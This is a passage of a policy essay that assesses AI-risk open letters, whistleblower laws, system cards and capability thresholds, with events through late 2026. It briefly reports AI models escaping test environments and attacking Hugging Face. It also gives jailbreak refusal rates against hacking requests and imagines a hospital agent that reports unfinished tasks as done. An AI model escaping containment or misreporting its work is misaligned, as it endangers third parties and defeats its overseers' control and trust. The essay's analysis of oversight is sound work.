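| Supports binding rules that would restrict its own next model | The rules may stop a release | Backing general principles while lobbying against the details |
| Lets outside testers publish unfavourable findings | It cannot control what they write | Choosing which records they see |

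OpenAI's two-week halt in August belongs in the first row. It delayed the latest models, which is some evidence that the company took the danger seriously, but two weeks is a small sacrifice, and training then resumed under tighter controls. The announcements about models escaping their test environments belong in the second row. They embarrassed both companies, which also paused some evaluations, but they also showed that the models had impressive hacking skills. ARI complains that companies have still not been fully open about such incidents.

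An example for the fourth row is Anthropic's decision to let the evaluation group METR review its risk claims and publish serious criticisms. A company can also act on its own advice, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they brought forward their switch to newer encryption. Switching encryption is less disruptive than delaying a model, so it is weaker evidence about warnings that would require a delay.

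A company that keeps building AI may still be sincere when it warns about the risks, because it may be unwilling to stop alone. A regulator can ask the company for a written promise to stop if its rivals do, and then compare that promise with what the company's lobbyists say about any bill that would make it binding.

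## AI open letters and public statements, and what followed

Since 2023, researchers, executives and officials have published open letters and public statements about the dangers of AI. The table breaks eight of them into the parts of a warning and shows what had happened by 5 December 2026.

| Text | Danger | Addressee | Action | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | All AI labs, then governments | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately | No joint pause or moratorium |
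| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Human extinction | Nobody named | None | None | Leaders quoted it, and summits and institutes followed |
| "Right to warn" letter (June 2024) | Risks that companies keep secret | Advanced AI companies | Adopt four principles to protect staff who speak up | None | A narrower Californian law in 2025 |
| Red lines call (September 2025) | Engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, loss of control | Governments | Agree on enforceable limits for AI | End of 2026 | No agreement |
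| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Threats to national security, possible extinction | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | None | No prohibition |
| Five Eyes statement (June 2026) | Faster and larger cyberattacks | Boards and executives | Five security improvements | "Months" | Compliance unknown |
| Cyber defence letter (August 2026) | The same | Four groups, including governments and AI companies | A separate list for each group | "Limited window" | More signatories, but no commitments in the letter |
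| "Not a safe AI company" (November 2026) | A race to build self-improving AI | Anthropic named | None reported | None | Over 1,000 signatures in six days |

Only the red lines call gives a calendar date. The pause letter specifies the clearest action, but none of the parties it addressed took that action.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if labs did not stop quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, and the institute later counted 31,810.

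The call for a pause was specific enough to act on in most respects. It specified an action, a start date, a minimum length, work to do in the meantime and a second addressee in case the first refused. But it did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in measurable terms. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not work out whether its next model would exceed the limit. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the key companies, but they did not propose who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated, so a company that expected its rivals to carry on would have had no reason to stop.

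The signatories quoted OpenAI's policy that companies might "at some point" need independent reviews and limits on the growth of computing, and said that point had arrived. OpenAI had never tied the policy to an observable condition, so it could disagree.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, although it was doing other work on GPT-4 that raised safety questions. OpenAI was therefore already doing part of what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons, so the fact that it had not started on GPT-5 should not be counted as a success of the letter.

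### The sentence Altman signed

In May 2023 Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In one 22-word sentence, it says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, neither of whom had signed the pause letter, also signed the statement.

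The simplest explanation is that a pause would have stopped Altman's company from training its next model, whereas the one-sentence statement committed nobody to anything. But Altman may also have believed in the danger and thought a pause was the wrong remedy. Two weeks earlier, he had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, which would also have restricted OpenAI. His signature is consistent with both explanations, because a statement that calls for no action doesn't show which signatories would make a sacrifice.

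DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the statement was released as US and EU officials met in Sweden, with AI regulation on the agenda. The organisers may have had those officials in mind, but they did not ask them for anything.

### The trade between breadth and precision

Each detail in a letter gives some people a reason not to sign. Suppose 1,000 prominent people agree that AI could be catastrophic. The organiser adds an addressee, an action, a threshold, a deadline and a penalty, and each addition puts off a fifth of the people who remain. About 330 people would then sign (1,000 × 0.8⁵). The loss would be smaller if the same people objected to every detail.

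It also matters who drops out. If the 670 include the heads of the AI companies, the organiser has lost the people best able to carry out the request, though those who stay have agreed to something definite.

People who sign a long letter may still disagree with parts of it, and a journalist can use one signatory's objection to a single paragraph to question the whole letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) acknowledges that not all signatories agreed with the organisers completely, and that pranksters had added some names before the list was ready.

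The superintelligence statement seems to contradict this trade-off. Its signatories called for a prohibition, a much larger demand than a six-month pause, yet the Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatories. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

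Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, did not exist, so most signatories had nothing to give up. Their demand was large but imprecise, since the statement does not specify who would impose the ban or how an inspector would recognise a forbidden project. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and "strong public buy-in". An official carrying this out would have to decide what share of scientists and voters was enough, and signatories such as Bannon and Rice might disagree about the answer.

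One way around this trade-off is to publish several proposals of increasing difficulty. Amodei did this on 12 September 2026 in an essay summarised in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, the third would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and the hardest would be a full slowdown or pause. A government can accept the first two and refuse the rest, and everyone can see which ones it accepted.

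Amodei also committed Anthropic, without needing anyone else's agreement, to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, with desks, access badges and laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The essay's most specific proposal was therefore the first that a second company agreed to adopt. By contrast, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the companies had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

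### The red lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), signed by more than 300 prominent people, urged governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and to have the agreement in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society led the campaign.

Governments have not met this target and, with less than four weeks left, almost certainly won't. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline is almost a year later than the original one.

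The campaign's own plan was less ambitious than its headline and aimed only to start negotiations by the end of 2026. Governments could endorse a first set of red lines at the Delhi summit in February and refine them in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either they would begin work on a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would announce treaty talks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a precedent the organisers cite, took several years to negotiate.

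The call has an addressee and a deadline, but the action is incomplete because the organisers do not endorse any particular red line. They give examples, such as forbidding AI systems that copy themselves without human permission, and leave the choice to diplomats and scientists. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records specific limits that a small group of Chinese and Western scientists had already named in March 2024. Leaving the list open probably helped the later campaign recruit more widely, but it also means that governments could comply without changing anything. For example, the United States and China have already agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and they could sign that again and call it a red line.

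The nearest thing to an agreement came on 22 September 2026. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement with three sets of requests:

- AI companies should test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
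- UN members should consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

This is more detailed than the red lines call, and the last request outlines a trigger. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most advanced models, so the statement lacks the support of the governments with the most authority over those companies. The 21 countries also asked others only to "consider" the new body, which they could do without creating one.

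### Specific requests in human rights reviews

Diplomats have long chosen between verbs like "consider" and "establish". In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, every member state takes questions about its human rights record roughly every five years. Other states make recommendations, and the state under review either accepts each one or "notes" it, which is usually a polite refusal.

The political scientist Edward McMahon sorted these recommendations into five levels according to how much they demanded. The table adds comparable requests about AI.

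| Level | What the state must do | Comparable request about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek help or share information | Share reports of serious incidents |
| 2 | Continue what it is doing | Build on existing UN mechanisms |
| 3 | Consider a change | Consider a new international body |
| 4 | Take action of a general kind | Make extinction risk a global priority |
| 5 | Take a specific action | Pause training for six months |

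In *The Universal Periodic Review: A Work in Progress* (2012), McMahon found that states accepted almost every recommendation to continue existing work but far fewer of those that required a specific action. This supports the claim that precision reduces agreement among governments as well as among signatories.

It is harder to show that states carry out specific recommendations more often than vague ones. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that monitors the process, reported in *Beyond Promises* (2014) that states had acted at least partly on about 48% of recommendations by the midpoint between reviews. But comparing vague and specific recommendations has two problems, which bias the result in opposite directions. Vague recommendations look more successful than they are, because almost any activity can count as "strengthening efforts". States also tend to accept specific recommendations that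 they already meant to carry out, so these would have a high success rate even if precision had no effect.

The success rate alone is a poor guide, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose states accept 90 of 100 vague recommendations and act on 40% of those, and accept 50 of 100 specific ones and act on 60%. The vague recommendations lead to 36 actions and the specific ones to 30. Counting actions therefore favors vague recommendations, but the specific ones might still achieve more if the 36 actions are mostly speeches and the 30 include new laws.

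The comparison with AI letters is loose because the head of an AI company can ignore an open letter, while every state must answer the recommendations it receives in the review.

### The right to warn and the whistleblower laws

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter to the companies, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of the 13 signed anonymously.

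They also noted that ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they feared came from legal conduct. An engineer who reported that a model could help make a biological weapon might have no protection if no law forbade building the model.

The companies responded differently to the letter's four requests. OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned this policy in May 2024, after the news site Vox exposed it and before the letter appeared. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* noted the reversal. On this point, the letter asked other companies to make a change that OpenAI, its main target, had already announced.

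California went furthest in turning the requests into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report AI dangers.

| What the employees asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No contract that forbids criticism about risks | No contract that stops certain staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous channel inside each large developer |
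| Freedom to raise concerns in public, with trade secrets protected | Protection for reports to state or federal authorities, or to certain people in the company |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information if other channels fail | No equivalent |

The law protects staff who report a substantial danger even if nobody has broken a rule, which closes part of the gap the employees described. But it covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have qualified. A channel that ends inside the company also does not meet the aim of the principles, which Saunders describes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as letting staff raise concerns without having to trust the company to handle them properly.

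The letter plausibly helped to produce this law. Two of its signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly criticised OpenAI in August 2024 for opposing SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also protected whistleblowers. The governor vetoed that bill, and its author, Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53. However, Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, four months before the letter. A group of experts appointed by the governor also recommended whistleblower protection in 2025.

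The letter cannot have led to the whistleblower protection in the EU's AI Act, because the European Parliament had approved the Act before the letter, in March 2024. In the United States, senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would extend similar protection nationally. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Two calls to prepare for cyberattacks

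By 2026 some warnings had become much more practical. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of six agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States told company leaders that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. They recommended disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, installing security updates faster, dealing with unsupported software, restricting access to critical systems and rehearsing their response to a breach.

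The agencies admitted that none of this was new. They wanted boards to treat it as urgent, because managers decide whether security staff get the money and authority to do it. Addressing boards was sensible, but the advice gives no way to tell when a company has done enough. A company that cuts its repair time from 60 days to 30 has followed it. Yet that same month CISA, which co-signed the statement, gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, 27 days less than the company takes.

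British ministers gave business leaders a figure they could plan with. Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* reports the ministers' estimate, from the UK's AI Security Institute, that the hacking abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Over a year, that is an eightfold increase instead of a nearly threefold one. A board that reviews its defences every January could therefore face attackers eight times as capable as those it planned for by the time of its next review.

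In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned of danger to hospitals and water treatment plants. The signatories made separate requests of four groups, so no group had to work out which parts applied to it. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, reports that they asked organisations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses and security companies to build defensive tools that essential services can use. They asked governments to share intelligence and pay for defence, and AI companies to give defenders access to their best models during major attacks, along with money and training.

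OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore asking AI companies for help that they could have given themselves. Sabin found that the signatories had made no commitments and set no deadlines. A promise might have read:

> By 1 October, each AI company that signed this letter will give 50 hospitals access to its best defensive model and pay for a week of training. On 1 November, each of us will publish how many hospitals are using it.

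Some of the smaller companies would have refused to sign that. The group instead grew to more than 150, including Google, several large banks and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had a particular reason to care because two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and attacked it, as DW reported.

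DW also noted that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by about a third the previous year. The signatories asked governments to fund cyber defence. In the United States, they could have made the more precise request to restore a stated number of those posts. That would have been easier to check, but it would have meant criticising the president's policy. Companies can be more definite about their own conduct, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in December when they gave a date for switching to newer encryption.

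### Accusing one company

The November 2026 statement is a verdict on Anthropic, which it calls "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) summarises the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers, again from the Center for AI Safety, also criticised Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

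A verdict that a company is unsafe can help someone who already has a choice to make. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, an investor could decide not to buy them. An engineer could turn down a job there. But both also need to know whether the alternative is better, and the engineer can't learn from a verdict on Anthropic alone whether OpenAI or Google is safer.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words, but they probably disagreed about which it should change. Adding a request would have divided them, which is the same trade-off between breadth and precision. The statement appeared less than three weeks ago, so it is too soon to judge its effect.

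### The case for a vague statement

The 2023 extinction statement was meant to open up discussion of the most severe AI risks, which its organisers wrote were difficult for people to voice concerns about. It was also meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. The organisers did not claim to be proposing a policy.

Suppose 100 AI researchers all fear a catastrophe, but each will say so publicly only if at least 30 others do. Nobody goes first, so each may conclude that the rest are not worried. If an organiser collects their signatures in private and publishes them together, their fear becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The researchers have learnt nothing new about AI, but they now know that their colleagues share their fear, so the next one to raise the subject at a conference takes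 less of a risk.

A short, vague sentence helps researchers reveal a belief they share, which an argument about remedies would hide. It also helps officials. A minister who mentions human extinction may look eccentric unless they can point to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies.

Other people may later act on the warning. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Different people usually raise the problem and develop the proposal. On this view, it would be unfair to criticise the extinction statement for lacking a plan, because it was meant to get the problem recognised, and specialists could then supply the plans.

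If the defence is right, officials should have cited the statement and discussed severe risks more openly, and then adopted measures they were not already preparing. They did cite it and discuss severe risks more openly. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly within a day or so. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole one-sentence statement in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of experts on AI. That November, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

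### Summits, institutes and laws

The third prediction is harder to test, because much of the government activity after May 2023 had begun earlier.

| Measure | Before the extinction statement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission proposed it in April 2021 | It became law in 2024 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | The government announced £100 million for a taskforce in April 2023 | The taskforce became the institute in November 2023 |
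| Bletchley summit | Sunak met the heads of three AI companies on 24 May 2023 | Sunak announced the summit on 7 June |
| Company safety thresholds | No joint commitment | Sixteen companies promised to set them at the Seoul summit in May 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | No bill | The governor signed it in September 2025 |

Of the events that followed the statement, the Bletchley summit is the most likely to have resulted from it, since Sunak announced the summit eight days later. But officials must have been discussing it for some time, and his meeting with the executives may have mattered more than the statement. The Seoul commitments were new, but they grew out of the Bletchley summit, so the statement contributed to them only if it helped bring that summit about.

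Common knowledge of experts' concern also did little to stop governments from changing course. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. The following month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Both countries then removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. By mid-2026, the summits were exposing a growing split between the United States and China, according to the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). All the officials involved could have known about the extinction statement, but knowing that experts are worried is not enough to decide what a government should give up.

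We can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without the statement. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed researchers and ministers at the same time, and could have led to both the letters and the summits. Many signatories were also advising governments in private, so it is hard to separate the effect of their signatures from the effect of their advice. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal who influenced them.

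The influence of a precise demand is at least easier to trace. If a law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no existing law, a historian can compare its wording with the 2024 letter and look for meetings between its drafters and the signatories. A historian can't do the same for the call to make reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority", because almost any law on AI might have resulted from it. The influence of vague statements is therefore easy to exaggerate, and it is also hard to prove that they had none.

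### Who fills in the details

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement, but they did not publicly agree on anything more definite until September 2026. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Berkowitz describes how Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all endorsed that call within nine hours. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. The extinction statement's organisers had hoped that each person would find it easier to speak after others had, and this looks like an example.

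But more than three years had passed, and the executives were also reacting to Coxon's resignation and to AI models that had broken out of tests. If the worst dangers are a decade away, spending three years building agreement may be worthwhile. But Amodei's essay warned that AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. On that timescale, if a statement takes years to lead to a proposal, most or all of the time to act will be gone.

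The delay also affects who writes the proposal. At the end of September, AI companies signed what Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as a "morally binding" accord to police themselves. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Huamani and Chan quote a similar complaint from Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival company Cohere. Responding to Amodei's essay, Gomez wrote that a few powerful companies in one country would decide the standards and the speed limit for everyone.

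Organisers who want wide support can reduce this problem by publishing two documents on the same day. The first can be a single sentence that anyone who shares the concern can sign. The second can make a few specific requests, each to a named minister or executive, with a deadline for replying. The Future of Life Institute did something similar when it published policy recommendations to go with its pause letter. A chief executive who signs only the sentence can then expect journalists to ask which requests the company will accept.

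## System cards and the decisions they inform

Most people who sign open letters about AI cannot test the models they are worried about. Developers can, and they publish many of their results in system cards. But a developer that finds a danger may not know who else needs to prepare for it, and readers of the card may not learn what to do about it.

### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a summary of one or two pages. It would explain what the model was for, which uses its makers advised against, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example was a model that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender. A camera maker could use the card to see which groups' smiles the model would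 miss most often.

Developers later adopted the name "system card" because their products also include filters and monitoring around the model. The cards also grew much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers how the company trained the model, how its own staff use it, how often it makes up facts, and whether users can trick it into giving forbidden help. It also covers whether the model obeys restrictions and how close it comes to dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) examines those abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

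A card can come too late to inform some decisions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported a week later that Google had still not published it. Companies that adopted the model in those weeks did so without the card.

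Cards also change after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) added new test results to the GPT-6 Astra card, and then an appendix on always-on agents that use the model. A customer who read the card on launch day would have to check the change log to learn about either addition.

### Who reads a card, and what they decide

| Reader | Decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's release committee | Whether to release, delay or restrict the model | Evidence that the safeguards work, before the launch date |
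| Business customer | Which jobs to give the model, and with what checks | How it fails at those jobs |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate or order a restriction | Results it can compare between companies |
| Outside evaluator | What to test next | Methods detailed enough to repeat |
| Member of the public | Whether to use the model, and for what | A short list of things not to rely on it for |

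The release committee has the most authority over the model, and it decides before the other readers see the card. At Google, for example, before general release a governance body must approve a written argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. For the release decision, a published card therefore mostly records what the company has already decided.

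Test results can still change a release if they arrive early enough. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its preliminary findings, delivered four days later, showed that the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening when one layer of safeguards was switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

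Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI was repairing a backup. But the company received the preliminary findings 18 days before the release, when it could still change the model. The public learned of the problem 15 days after the release, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

### One finding from each company

In tests for Anthropic's November card, teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these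 results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees with the conclusion.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, while its companion model, Sol, fell below that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). In the April 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI defined High as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

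Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) was more reassuring on the same subject. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

The table covers only the findings themselves, since a company may give instructions elsewhere.

| Finding | Addressee outside the company | Action | Condition | Date |
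|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2 | None | None | A threshold, but no score that would cross it | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement | None | None for outsiders | The High threshold | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon: no significant acceleration of AI research | None | None | "Significant", without a number | None |

A regulator who reads these findings learns about the models but isn't given an action to take or a deadline. That is reasonable if the risk is low and the company has dealt with it, but outsiders need a way to check whether that is true. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't explain how much higher the biology results would have to be to cross the threshold. Without that explanation, a reader won't know whether to worry if the next model's best report scores 4 out of 10.

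The findings are also hard to compare. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, and Mowshowitz disagreed. OpenAI's "High", Google's "no significant acceleration" and METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic might all be accurate, but a regulator could not use them to rank the three companies.

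A few more sentences would make such a finding usable. The invented developer Arden might write:

> To the national AI institute: no plan that experts produced with this model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If any plan produced with our next model scores 5 or more, we will limit its biology features to vetted users before release and tell you within 48 hours. Please tell us by 1 March if you think 5 is too high.

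### What a chemical safety data sheet adds

Chemical suppliers write a similar document for their customers, called a safety data sheet. It has 16 sections in a fixed order, under a United Nations system that many countries have adopted. Several sections consist mainly of instructions. The table gives examples for bleach, with invented equivalents for a hospital that uses an AI model to update patient records.

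| Section of the data sheet | Bleach | AI model in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Emergency telephone number | Whom to call at the developer at night |
| Hazards | Burns skin and eyes | Sometimes reports a task as finished when it is not |
| First aid | Rinse the eyes with water for several minutes | Restore damaged records from last night's backup |
| Accidental release | Air the room and absorb the spill | Cut off the model's access and keep its logs |
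| Handling and storage | Keep away from acids | Do not let the model delete records |
| Protective equipment | Wear gloves and goggles | Have a pharmacist check every change to a dose |

A hospital manager whose AI agent has just altered 400 prescriptions would have to search a system card that is several hundred pages long and mostly describes tests. By contrast, the safety data sheet for bleach has a section on accidental releases that a worker can turn to right after a spill.

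Developers do publish some practical advice. Google writes its model cards partly for people who build products with its models, and in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind hopes that more information will help them build robust and responsible products. A data sheet for hospitals would go further by listing which permissions to withhold.

The comparison has limits. Bleach behaves the same way in every hospital, but a model may behave differently when a customer connects it to new software. A data sheet also reaches only the product's users. Criminals could use a model to attack a hospital that has never dealt with the developer and has no reason to read its documents.

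A standard format doesn't guarantee accurate contents. *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets* (Kolp, Williams and Burtan, 1995) checked 150 chemical data sheets and found that only 11% were accurate in all four areas examined, which included health effects and first aid. Many countries have since standardised the format, but the information suppliers enter still has to be checked.

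### Thresholds that can bind a decision

A capability threshold ties a test result to safeguards that the developer has already promised. Like other triggers, it can let people settle an argument early that they would otherwise have days before a launch.

In April 2026, Google added triggers that apply before a model reaches the "critical" level, which gives the company more lead time. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company must assess the risk and take proportionate precautions when a model reaches a "tracked" level. One tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, or how well a model can conceal what it is doing and recognise its circumstances.

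### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI first published its thresholds, which it calls the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In cybersecurity, the top level is "Critical". A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and turns them into working attacks without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

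Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment or requirement | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 28 August | New security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Announced limits on access to its strongest cyber abilities |
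| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient for release | Released the model |

OpenAI took the first step before it was sure. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its preliminary conclusion the night before the announcement. It moved risky work into isolated environments and added monitoring while testing continued. These precautions required less certainty than cancelling the model would have.

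OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that followed. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

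OpenAI had not set a number for "many" critical systems, so it still had to judge whether this amounted to success against many of them. The company decided that it did and accepted the obligation to add stronger safeguards. A company in more of a hurry could have rated the model High on the same results.

OpenAI then limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to more defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but gave no date. Everyone else would get a more restricted version. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, this version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

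That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, which is why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. This figure doesn't estimate how often attackers would get help, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has other filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

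The threshold is a likely cause of the announcement of 7 August, the pause on work that didn't meet the new controls and the staged release, because all three followed the steps in OpenAI's own rules. But OpenAI might still have restricted Astra without a formal threshold, and its two-week pause in training that month was a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra.

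The announcement was most useful to outsiders where it described something they could plan for. OpenAI warned customers that its safety checks might stop legitimate work, and that tasks sent through its API would stop without giving the user a chance to approve them. A company can prepare by having someone check on long overnight jobs.

OpenAI also began telling the maintainers of the affected software about two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found and used during a test. The maintainers could fix the flaws, so these private messages may have been the most actionable warnings of the episode.

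### When the author can change the rule

A developer can change a threshold it set for itself. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that a single developer could not achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable governments. It therefore separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

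The argument about rivals follows the same logic as the hypothetical in which two companies can each delay a release. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and it made the promise anyway. An engineer who joined the company because of that promise, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, would have been relying on a commitment that lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic could have preserved more of the promise's value by naming the rivals whose agreement it needed and promising to stop if they did too.

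The policy continued to change, and in August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

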